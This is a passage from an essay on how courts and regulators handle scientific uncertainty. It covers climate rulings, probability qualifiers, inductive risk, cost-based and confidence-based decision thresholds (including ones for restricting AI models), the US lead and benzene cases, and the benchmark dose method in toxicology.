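The court found a violation on a different ground. If little of the emissions budget remained in 2031, the state would have to cut emissions so fast that the cuts would severely restrict people's freedom. Nobody could know whether this would happen, but the risk was serious enough that parliament had to reduce it in advance. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to make rules for emission targets after 2030. It wanted the targets to reach far enough ahead for people and firms to plan, but accepted that parliament could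 set them in stages, because fixing the whole path too early could mean missing technical opportunities.

The order's instructions to parliament don't include the 67% or any other probability, but the uncertainty is intact in substance because it shaped what the court required. If the court had been certain that the budget was several gigatonnes larger, the case for urgent planning would have been weaker, and if it had been certain that the budget was smaller, the 2030 target itself would have been at risk.

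Buser (2022), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, thinks the court gave the legislature too much benefit of the doubt. In practice, the court required only that parliament set the later path sooner than planned, and by statute instead of government ordinance. Buser argues that the court could have narrowed the uncertainty by treating an equal share per person and a temperature low enough to avoid tipping points as legal minimums, and that it could also have adjusted the burden of proof.

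Buser's method would settle the part of the uncertainty that comes from value judgements, such as how countries should divide the budget. It would not remove the uncertainty of 400 gigatonnes either way, which comes from the physics. For that part, the outcome would depend mostly on who bears the burden of proof. Parliament went further than the court required, and Buser says it trapped itself on an ambitious path by doing so, so the order may have had more effect than one would expect from its text.

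### The International Court of Justice and 1.5°C

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave its opinion on states' climate duties in July 2025. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets treaties and customary law that bind states. In November 2024, the judges met privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other climate scientists, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*. The court relied mainly on IPCC reports, which the participants accepted as the best available science.

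The opinion repeats many qualifiers correctly. For example, the judges kept "more likely than not" for the chance that warming reaches 1.5°C before 2040 even with very low emissions. But the opinion states some findings differently from *Synthesis Report of the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6)*, by Lee, Calvin and colleagues, which summarizes the IPCC's latest round of reports.

| Subject | IPCC synthesis report | Court's opinion |
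|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise since 1971 | Humans "very likely" the main driver | Same |
| Extreme weather | Humans "likely" raised the chance of compound events, such as a heatwave during a drought (high confidence) | Humans "likely" raised the chance of heatwaves, heavy rain, droughts and tropical cyclones |
| Greenhouse gas levels | Carbon dioxide highest in 2 million years (high confidence); methane and nitrous oxide highest in 800,000 years (very high confidence) | All three highest in 800,000 years (very high confidence) |
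| Vulnerable people | 3.3–3.6 billion live in highly vulnerable contexts (high confidence) | 3.3–3.6 billion are highly vulnerable |
| Harm to nature and people | Widespread (high confidence) | Widespread |

The judges' sentence on extreme weather combines two IPCC sentences. They took the list of heatwaves, rain, droughts and cyclones from a sentence in which the IPCC says only that the evidence has strengthened since its previous report. They took "likely" from the next sentence, which is about events that happen together. The combined version probably understates the human role in heatwaves, about which the IPCC is surer, and may overstate it for cyclones.

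The change to the statement about greenhouse gases is harmless. If carbon dioxide is at its highest level in two million years, it is also at its highest in 800,000, and scientists can be at least as sure about the shorter period. But the IPCC had not given that rating to its claim about carbon dioxide.

The confidence levels may be missing because of where the IPCC puts them. Each level appears in brackets at the end of a sentence, or sometimes at the end of a paragraph, where it applies to everything before it. The figure for vulnerable people comes four sentences before its "high confidence", so anyone who quotes only the figure will lose the qualifier without noticing.

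A qualifier can also move to a stronger claim. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a law firm's summary, quotes the court as accepting that greenhouse gas emissions are "unequivocally the dominant cause" of warming since the mid-20th century. Lee and colleagues wrote that human activities have "unequivocally caused" warming. They gave the size of each contribution as a likely range, with the sun and volcanoes contributing between −0.1 and +0.1°C, far less than humans. These ranges make "dominant" a reasonable description, but Lee and colleagues had applied "unequivocally" to the simpler claim that humans caused warming.

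None of these changes is likely to have affected the court's conclusions. The lack of a probability in the 1.5°C goal matters more. At a climate conference in 2011, governments noted that their pledges fell short of the emission cuts needed for "a likely chance" of staying below 2°C or 1.5°C. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they set the goal of holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts towards 1.5°C, without mentioning any probability. The court decided, based on what the parties had agreed after Paris, that 1.5°C was now the primary goal. It concluded that national climate plans must together be "capable of achieving" that goal.

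The court's account of the duty does not specify how likely plans must be to succeed to count as "capable" of achieving the goal. Plans with a 20% chance of success are capable in one sense, and even plans with a 60% chance could fail.

The judges cite the governments' 2023 review of progress, which concluded that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting emissions by 43% by 2030. In the IPCC's work, 43% was the middle of a range from 34% to 60%, for scenarios with a better than even chance of meeting the goal. A government that reads only "43%" cannot tell that it is accepting odds not much better than even, or that the German advisers chose a 67% chance.

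However, uncertainty does affect another duty in the opinion, which requires states to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The court requires more of states as harm becomes more probable or more serious, and new scientific findings can raise the standard. States cannot wait for full certainty, because a state that ignores plausible signs of risk fails in its duty. But the court doesn't specify how much a given probability of harm requires of states, so two governments could honestly disagree about it.

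### The US endangerment finding

In American law, people have used the same scientific uncertainty to argue for opposite results. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate pollutants from new vehicles once its administrator judges that they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This standard can be met without proof of harm.

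In 2003 the EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because nobody could "unequivocally" establish that they caused global warming. The agency had in effect replaced the Clean Air Act's test with one that was much harder to meet. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), holding that scientific uncertainty could excuse the agency only if it was too profound for the agency to make a reasoned judgement.

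The EPA's endangerment finding of December 2009 relied heavily on IPCC reports, including the conclusion that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. Industry groups and some states argued that the science was too uncertain, but a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012. "Very likely" is more than enough to meet a test of what one may reasonably anticipate, but it would have failed the 2003 test.

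When the EPA proposed in 2025 to repeal the 2009 finding, it argued on legal grounds that the Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions because of global climate change. It also argued on scientific grounds that the finding had been too pessimistic and had claimed too much certainty. For the scientific argument, the agency drew on a report by five researchers whom the Department of Energy had chosen.

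Better evidence could bring the finding back if the EPA repeals it because the science is too uncertain, but not if the reason is that the agency has no legal authority. In that case, even a "virtually certain" danger would create no duty under this part of the Act. Whether the repeal is a verdict on climate science therefore depends on which argument the final rule adopts.

### Why officials like single numbers

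The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for conclusions that are more definite than the evidence allows. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he gives the example of the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicts a bill's effect on the federal budget over the next ten years and reports the main result as a single number. In 2010 it estimated that the health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion, although nobody could know how employers, patients and insurers would respond to such a large change.

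Manski thinks analysts give one number instead of a range largely because their audience rewards it. Officials ask for one number and tend to ignore ranges. He repeats a story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle. Analysts can always produce a single number by making stronger assumptions, but each added assumption makes the result less believable.

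Manski argues that false certainty leads to worse decisions. An official who believes that a policy will save exactly $138 billion has no reason to hedge, run a pilot or pay for research. False certainty also makes disagreements harder to resolve. If two teams publish different numbers based on different untested assumptions, readers may think that one team has made an error, even though the data are compatible with both. Manski wants analysts to publish the range that the evidence supports and show how much each assumption narrows it.

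The usual reply is that courts and regulated firms need definite rules. A car maker designing an engine has to know the emission limit, and a judge has to be able to say whether the firm exceeded it. The German order supports this reply. The judges could not use the council's budget to test the 2030 target because the budget was so uncertain, and they then insisted on clear targets for later years so that people could plan.

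This is a good reason to put a number in a rule, but not to hide the range from the people who choose the number. A speed limit can be set at exactly 50 km/h even though nobody thinks driving suddenly becomes dangerous at 51. Parliament can likewise see that a budget of 6.7 gigatonnes could be off by more than half and still set exact annual limits.

Problems arise when people later treat the chosen number as a scientific finding. Scientists estimated the harm at different temperatures, and governments decided how much of it to accept when they chose 1.5°C. The International Court of Justice accurately describes 1.5°C as a "scientifically based consensus target", but its opinion also quotes the IPCC's view that 1.5°C is not "safe" for most nations.

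### What the cases document

Qualifiers changed in several ways in these cases. The changes are mostly well documented because the texts are public, but people's reasons for making them mostly have to be inferred.

| Mechanism | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining:** governments trade a stronger qualifier for a narrower claim | The 2021 session record shows each version of the headline | That the narrowing was mainly diplomatic |
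| **Self-censorship:** authors leave out findings that governments would dispute | Interviews with IPCC authors | How often it happens, and which findings it removes |
| **Seepage:** attacks make scientists more cautious | Only that middling qualifiers are common | That attacks are the cause |
| **Careless quotation:** a qualifier disappears or moves to another claim | The IPCC's text and the international court's opinion differ | That the changes were accidental |
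| **Conversion:** a probability disappears when a finding becomes a goal | Governments wrote "a likely chance" in 2011 and no probability in 2015 | Why the negotiators left it out |
| **Deference:** uncertainty gives legislators more freedom | The German court gives this as its reason for leaving the 2030 target in place | That a firmer budget would have led to a stricter target |
| **Raising the bar:** officials demand more certainty than the law does | The EPA's 2003 decision and the Supreme Court's reply | That the officials used uncertainty as a pretext |
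| **Demand for one number:** officials prefer estimates without ranges | The budget office's published estimates | That the same preference shaped the climate texts |

The experiments on probability words showed that people misread them. Misreading could also have caused some of these changes, but none of the records shows a judge or delegate making that mistake.

The best-documented changes are not always the most important. Anyone can check that the international court left out a "high confidence", but restoring it would probably change nothing. The missing probability in the 1.5°C goal matters more, because until somebody chooses between a 50% and a 67% chance of meeting it, governments can disagree by 160 gigatonnes about how much the world may still emit and all say they are following the science.

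## How sure a regulator must be before acting

Governments adopted the 1.5°C goal without deciding how likely they wanted success to be, which scientists could not decide for them. Regulators face the same problem with any danger. Suppose assessors put the chance that a new AI model will help someone carry out a serious attack at 10%. A regulator can't decide whether to act from that number alone, because the decision also depends on what is at stake. A 10% chance of rain wouldn't justify canceling a picnic, but the same chance of a bridge collapsing would be a very good reason to close it.

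The argument behind this has two premises. The first is that a regulator can make two mistakes, restricting a harmless model or leaving a dangerous one alone, and that these mistakes do different amounts of harm. The second is that how likely the danger must be to justify a restriction depends on the harm each mistake would do. If both are true, evidence about a model's danger can't by itself determine how sure a regulator must be before acting, and someone also has to judge how harmful each mistake would be.

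### The cost-based threshold

Let *C* be the cost of a restriction, *H* the harm it would prevent if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. A regulator who restricts the model loses *C* either way. A regulator who does nothing loses *H* with probability *p*, an expected loss of *pH*. Restricting is therefore better when

*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

If the restriction costs $50 million and the attack would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold is 5%. At a probability of 10%, the expected damage is $100 million, twice the cost of the restriction, so the regulator should act. If the restriction would prevent only half the damage, *H* falls to $500 million, the threshold rises to 10%, and acting and not acting have the same expected cost.

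The one-in-fifteen threshold in the landslide experiment came from the same kind of calculation, with points instead of dollars.

One can also work backwards from a threshold to the ratio of harms it implies. A law that applies only when a model is "very likely" to be dangerous, meaning at least 90%, makes sense only if a needless restriction is nine times as bad as a missed danger. A "more likely than not" test treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Drafters who copy a likelihood word into a trigger adopt such a ratio, probably without having discussed it.

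The formula requires the probability of the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. The 85.5% from the laboratory trial of novices is the probability that AI helped them at all, which is very different from the probability that someone will use a model to cause $1 billion of damage. The figure must also be a probability that the event will happen. Dethier argues that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a claim under some statistical method, which makes its practical implications harder to work out. Dividing costs by harms gives a threshold probability, so a regulator can't compare the result directly with a classical confidence level.

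### Do scientists make this choice too?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists, like ministers, have to weigh the consequences of their decisions. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves one completely, so they must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question.

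Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, that scientists should report a hypothesis's probability and leave acceptance to others. People use one hypothesis for many decisions, so no single standard of acceptance can suit them all. Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. Suppose the chance is 1% and throwing the batch away costs $10,000. If a doctor would give it to children and an infected batch would do $100 million of harm, the threshold for throwing it away is 0.01%, and the doctor should do so. If a vet would give it to pet monkeys and the harm would be $100,000, the threshold is 10%, and the vet should use it. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them.

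Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that the probability is 1%, a scientist must first accept the hypothesis that it is 1%, which takes another judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that scientists don't work this way, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

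In the IPCC, authors report likelihoods and governments decide, which is close to Jeffrey's division of labour. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that values enter before scientists have any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on this study. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers for the EPA in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and each time they counted a different number of tumours. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count.

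A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth in a rat's liver as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who classifies them all as cancer. Calling them harmless risks public health, while calling them cancer risks needless costs for industry. Pathologists are usually not told which rats received which dose, but this could not fully prevent bias with dioxin because heavily dosed rats had other liver damage that could reveal their dose. People who test AI models make similar decisions when they judge, for example, whether a vague answer to a dangerous question counts as help.

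Douglas is clearly right that such choices affect the result and that ministers seldom hear about them, but it doesn't clearly follow that pathologists should apply their own views about public health and industrial costs. They could publish two counts, with and without the borderline cases, so the regulator can see the difference. That works for a few large choices. But any study also involves many small ones, and nobody can report every combination, so some value judgements will remain in the numbers.

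Scientists who advise governments also have to choose how to express a result. An IPCC author who thinks a probability is "around 90%" must choose between "likely" and "very likely", and may reasonably consider what readers will do with each. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that science advisers cannot, for practical reasons, avoid such value judgements. Philosophers still dispute this. Brian MacGillivray rejected the argument as it applies to risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, replied that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument, but that research still involves trade-offs no formal method can settle.

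### When the range straddles the threshold

Suppose the assessors accept Douglas's point and give a range of 2% to 30% for the chance of a serious attack. If the restriction costs $50 million and an attack would cause $1 billion in damage, the threshold is still 5%. At 2% the expected damage is $20 million, so the regulator should not restrict the model, but at 30% it is $300 million, so the regulator should restrict it.

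One response is to pick a single number anyway. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate policy because he considers expected value a well-founded method and thinks people should do their best with the probabilities they have. The midpoint of the range is 16%, which favours restriction. But nothing in the evidence supports choosing the midpoint, and a regulator who has to defend the decision in court will have trouble justifying the 16%.

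Another response is to judge each option by its worst case within the range. Decision theorists call this the maximin expected utility rule. Restriction costs $50 million whatever the probability, and inaction has a worst expected loss of $300 million, so the rule favours restriction. Its weakness is that it considers only one end of the range. If assessors know almost nothing and answer "0% to 100%", the rule favours every restriction that costs less than the harm. Regulators would then impose the heaviest restrictions on the technologies they understood least, however weak the reasons for suspicion.

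A compromise is to take a weighted average of the two ends. If *a* is the weight on the pessimistic end, restriction is better when

300*a* + 20(1 − *a*) > 50,

which works out as *a* > 0.107. A regulator who gives the pessimistic end even 11% of the weight should act. The compromise makes the decision less extreme, but it only moves the problem, since somebody now has to justify the weight.

All these rules also leave out how confident the assessors are in the range. The calculation is the same whether they are fairly sure of "2% to 30%" or only guessed it.

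### Higher stakes, wider ranges

In *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability and Decision* (2017), Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill tried to give confidence a role in decision-making by applying a decision model that Hill had published in 2013.

The model starts from a trade-off between confidence and precision. To use Bradley, Helgeson and Hill's ranges, you might have a little confidence that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 40% and 60%, more confidence that it is between 30% and 70%, and a lot that it is between 10% and 90%. Each range contains the one before, and you can always become more confident by giving a wider range.

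The more that is at stake in a decision, the more confidence it requires. The decision-maker takes the narrowest range of probabilities that the experts hold with at least the required confidence, and applies a rule such as maximin to it. A rough best estimate is enough for small decisions, but large ones require considering less plausible probabilities too.

Suppose a regulator has to decide about two AI models, one that might help people commit coupon fraud and another that might help with the serious attack. All the stakes are a thousand times larger in the second case, so the threshold is 5% in both. Suppose also that the experts give the same ranges for both.

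| Experts' confidence in the range | Probability of harm | Worst expected loss from fraud (restriction costs $50,000) | Worst expected loss from attack (restriction costs $50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3–4% | $40,000 | $40 million |
| Medium | 3–10% | $100,000 | $100 million |
| High | 2–30% | $300,000 | $300 million |

A regulator might accept low confidence in the fraud case. The worst expected loss is then $40,000, which is less than the cost of the restriction, so the regulator does not restrict the model. The same regulator wants high confidence in the attack case and has to consider probabilities up to 30%. The worst expected loss is then $300 million, so the regulator restricts the model. The simple threshold gives the same answer in both cases because it depends only on the ratio of cost to harm. Maximin also gives the same answer in both if the range of probabilities stays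 fixed.

Demanding high confidence led the regulator to act sooner here, although it normally suggests waiting for better proof. This is because the regulator demands confidence in the whole range of probabilities, and the range has to be wide to meet that standard. The same demand can also weigh against acting if the restriction itself might do great harm, for example by withholding a model that hospitals depend on, because the wider range will then include bad outcomes from acting as well.

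Bradley, Helgeson and Hill leave the level of confidence required for given stakes to a "cautiousness coefficient", which should come from the people affected or their representatives. A more cautious regulator might require medium confidence even for coupon fraud, and would then restrict both models. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill regard this as an advantage, because scientists supply the ranges while the public decides how cautious to be. That gives Jeffrey much of what he wanted, but it doesn't address the judgements that Douglas found inside the data.

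The IPCC's reports don't contain enough information to use the model fully. In 2013 the panel concluded with high confidence that the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. "Likely" allows a chance of up to about a third that warming falls outside that range, so the statement implies, with high confidence, that the chance of more than 6°C is at most about a third. The panel also concluded, with medium confidence, that this chance is below 10%. These statements conflict if each outcome has one proper confidence level, but they are compatible if confidence applies to the probability range, since the panel can have high confidence in a wide range and medium confidence in a narrower one.

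Bradley, Helgeson and Hill criticize the IPCC because its guidance doesn't tell authors how to trade a narrower range against lower confidence. They also found no case in which IPCC authors deliberately answered one question at two confidence levels. An author who reports only one level has partly chosen how cautious the reader will be. They recommend that authors report more than one level where they can, and that governments say in advance which levels they need. An AI assessment could report two levels in one sentence, such as "The chance is below 10% (medium confidence) and below 30% (high confidence)."

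A critic recommended against adopting a later version of the idea. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) attributes this opposition to an "overzealous Bayesianism" unsuited to the IPCC. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill had raised a harder problem in 2017, which is that confidence has no common scale. One team may rate as "high" what another rates as "medium", and a regulator who picks a range by its confidence label will then treat similar evidence differently.

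### Belief and plausibility

Experts who disagree about AI catastrophe may also be answering different questions. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that regulators assess the strength of the evidence for a danger separately from the strength of the evidence against it. "P(doom)" is the informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Lohn's illustration is a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. One face in six definitely has a star, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6. Four faces could have one, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance, and it shrinks as people see more faces.

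For a catastrophe, an expert can divide a total of 1 between certainty that it will happen (*c*), certainty that it won't (*n*) and ignorance (*i*). Belief is *c*, plausibility is *c* + *i*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *c*/(*c* + *n*). Very different states of knowledge can then give the same probability:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
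|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Experts A and B both tell a regulator "25%", but A knows the odds and B knows almost nothing. From the number alone, the regulator can't tell that a trial is worth paying for only in B's case.

The same arithmetic may explain some disagreements. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of it causing human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics thought they had much stronger evidence against extinction. Nobody asked the groups about this, so it is only a possibility. Other evidence suggests that they also disagreed about the case for expecting extinction, since the worried group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent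 ones.

The method's results depend heavily on how the analyst treats ignorance. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule for combining their views gives a belief and a plausibility of 0.042. Another rule, which counts disagreement between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange results, and that experts may be less accurate with these measures because they have had less practice using them.

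Expert B's 25% is also suspect, because it comes entirely from the ratio of 0.001 to 0.003, two very small amounts of evidence. Someone who split B's ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would get almost 50%. The method is useful for showing how little evidence supports a number, but it doesn't provide a standard for action. A regulator who compares plausibility with *C*/*H* will restrict almost everything that nobody understands, as with maximin, while one who uses belief will restrict almost nothing until the evidence has been gathered.

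### Lead and benzene

American courts have had to choose between similar positions. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act allowed it to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, but people also absorb it from food and old paint, and nobody can tell where the lead in a person's blood came from. Manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

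In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), five of nine judges sided with the agency. They held that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a smaller one. The probability that justifies regulation is therefore inversely proportional to the harm. The cost-based threshold also has the harm, *H*, as its denominator, but the judges did not use cost as the numerator. They also accepted that officials must make policy judgements, not just factual ones, to decide whether a risk is "significant".

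ELR (2011), a commentary on the case, quotes the court as saying that it "will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The court limited this to situations where the statute is precautionary, the science is unsettled, the rule protects public health and an expert official makes the decision. In 1977 Congress wrote a similar standard into the Act, and the EPA later applied that standard to greenhouse gases.

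The D.C. Circuit relied partly on an earlier case about a mining company that dumped waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, where cities drew their drinking water. No one had proved that swallowing the fibres causes cancer, but the judges still found a danger because cancer is so serious. They required the company to stop, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the evidence was weak.

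Four years after the lead decision, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lost a case over benzene, an industrial chemical. Studies had shown that heavy exposure causes leukaemia, and in 1978 the agency cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million and relied instead on a rebuttable presumption, a legal rule that treats something as true until the affected party proves otherwise. OSHA presumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing chemical is safe, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. It estimated that companies would have to invest about $266 million in equipment to reduce exposure for 35,000 workers. At refineries that produced benzene, first-year costs were about $82,000 for each worker protected.

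The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in 1980. Four of the nine justices held that OSHA must first find that benzene poses a significant risk at the existing limit, and could not instead make industry prove that a level was safe. A fifth justice agreed with the result for a different reason. Three of the first four added, in the words of the Court's official summary, that OSHA must show a significant risk is "at least more likely than not".

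The "more likely than not" standard applies to OSHA's finding about the size of the risk, so the harm itself can be much less likely than 50%. The lead opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes, which a reasonable person might well consider significant. OSHA would then have to show that it is more likely than not that the chance of death is at least that high. Like the IPCC's scheme, the test has two parts: the size of the risk and how sure the agency is about it. An official who reads "more likely than not" as "a 50% chance that workers will die" would set the bar hundreds of times too high.

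The two decisions are closer than they seem, because in both the agency needed to find a significant risk. The EPA had found one, while OSHA had argued that it didn't have to look. In Lohn's terms, OSHA acted on plausibility, because nobody could show that 10 parts per million was safe. Some AI companies likewise trigger extra safeguards when they cannot rule out a danger. The justices, however, required some belief that this level was harmful. The statutes also differed, since the lead law referred to danger, while the workplace law required standards to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate".

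The benzene and lead cases could still lead to different outcomes for the AI model in the table above. If a significant risk means a chance of at least 5%, and the experts' best estimate is 3–4%, an official would probably fail the benzene test. Under the reasoning in the lead case, the official could reply that a smaller chance is enough because the attack would be so harmful. A legislature that wants the second result should make the definition of "significant" depend on the severity of the harm, so that a court doesn't have to infer that severity matters.

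### Waiting for evidence about AI

A regulator can often wait for another study before deciding. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international panel of experts, calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly, so governments that act early may impose useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait may be unprepared for a serious harm.

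The cost-based threshold can be extended to cover this choice. Suppose a trial will settle whether the model is dangerous, and let *w* be the share of the harm that would happen before the results arrive. If the model is dangerous, waiting costs *wH* and then *C* for the late restriction. If it is harmless, waiting costs nothing. Waiting is therefore better than restricting now when

*p*(*wH* + *C*) < *C*.

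At a 10% probability of harm and the same costs as before, the regulator should wait if less than 45% of the damage would occur before the results arrive. If the possible damage is $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.45%. Waiting therefore makes sense for moderate harms that build up slowly, but very little sense for a disaster that could happen at any time.

This calculation overstates the case for waiting in two ways. First, it assumes that the trial settles the question. Developers had already released better models by the time Hong and colleagues published their trial, and a regulator who waits for such a trial will learn mostly about models that people have stopped using. Second, it assumes that an early restriction costs the full $50 million even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A regulator who can lift the restriction after six months would lose less.

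*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because researchers can more easily document harms that are simple to measure or have happened before, and because AI companies control much of the relevant information. The paper also points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It concludes that the first rules should help people find evidence, for example by requiring developers to document and disclose more about their systems.

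Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are more favourable to letting evidence guide AI rules, but they also want governments to help produce that evidence, including by encouraging developers to test models before release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. The two papers therefore disagree less about what to do first than their titles suggest. The open question between cautious and sceptical regulators is what evidence should be enough to justify more burdensome measures, such as delaying a release.

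The threshold helps explain why both sides can support disclosure. Suppose a reporting duty costs $1 million and would prevent a tenth of the $1 billion damage, because officials would notice some dangers in time. The harm avoided is $100 million, so the threshold is $1 million divided by $100 million, or 1%. The experts' estimates, from 2% to 30%, are all above it, so their disagreement no longer affects the decision. The estimate of a tenth is the weak point, because reports prevent harm only if someone reads them.

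The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. Restricting an AI model might prevent an attack, but it might also delay a medicine or leave defenders with worse tools than attackers. If regulators must avoid every possible danger, they can neither restrict the model nor leave it alone. This is a strong objection to any rule based only on the worst outcome of inaction. It is weaker against the cost-based threshold, which counts the harm from delaying the medicine in *C*, although someone still has to estimate that harm.

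Very large harms create a different problem, because *C*/*H* approaches zero as *H* grows. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and a regulator values each life at $10 million, a $50 million restriction is worthwhile even if the catastrophe's probability is below one in a billion. Jeffrey noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. Nobody can tell whether the probability of an event that has never happened is one in a billion or one in a trillion, so a regulator could justify almost any restriction this way. One protection is the requirement in the benzene case that an agency first find a significant risk, but this would also stop an agency from acting on a real danger that it could not yet measure.

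## Ways of writing uncertainty into limits and duties

After a legislature decides how sure officials must be, it has to turn that decision into instructions a factory manager can follow. Regulators of chemicals, food and nuclear reactors have done this for decades, and some AI laws and company policies now borrow their methods. A firm can tell whether it complies with the resulting rules, but what the rules require still depends on how much people know.

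### Starting from the cautious end of an estimate

Toxicologists traditionally derived a chemical's safe level from the highest dose at which a study found no harm. This rewards bad studies, because small studies miss effects that large ones would catch and so tend to produce higher "harmless" doses. If none of 10 animals given a dose falls ill, the true rate of illness at that dose could still be as high as 31%, according to EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012). If none of 50 falls ill, the upper limit is 7%.

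The benchmark dose, which the statistician Kenny Crump proposed in 1984, reverses the incentive. Analysts first choose a small but measurable response, often a 10% extra risk, which means illness in a tenth of the animals that would otherwise have stayed healthy. If *P*(*d*) is the share of animals that fall ill at dose *d*, the benchmark dose is the one at which

(*P*(*d*) − *P*(0)) / (1 − *P*(0)) = 0.10.

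If 20% of untreated animals fall ill anyway, the benchmark dose is the one at which 28% fall ill. Analysts fit a curve to the results at all the doses to get a best estimate of this dose. They then calculate the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval and use that as their starting point.

Suppose two laboratories test the same chemical, and both estimate a benchmark dose of 50 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. The second laboratory used a quarter as many animals, so its standard error is twice as large. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the lower bound is

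*L* = *B* × *e*^(−1.645*s*),

where *B* is the best estimate and *s* is the standard error of its logarithm.

| | Large study | Small study |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (mg/kg a day) | 50 | 50 |
| Standard error of the logarithm | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lower 95% bound | 36 | 26 |
| Limit, with the customary safety factor of 100 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The weaker study leads to a stricter limit. The manufacturer can get a higher limit by paying for a better study, but even perfect data would not raise it above 0.5 as long as the best estimate stays at 50.

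The lower bound is a poor way to compare chemicals, because a badly studied chemical will look more toxic than an equally toxic one with better data. EPA recommends comparing best estimates instead.

EPA's guidance has no legal force. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, requires its own panels to use the benchmark dose method, for example when they set acceptable daily intakes for food additives and pesticide residues. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) describes it as the preferred method in regulatory risk assessment.

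Basing a limit on the lower bound can work badly for nutrients. EFSA's current *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) warns that the gap between the amount of a nutrient people need and the amount that harms them may be smaller than the uncertainty. The lower bound then falls below what the body requires, and a limit set there to prevent poisoning would make people deficient.

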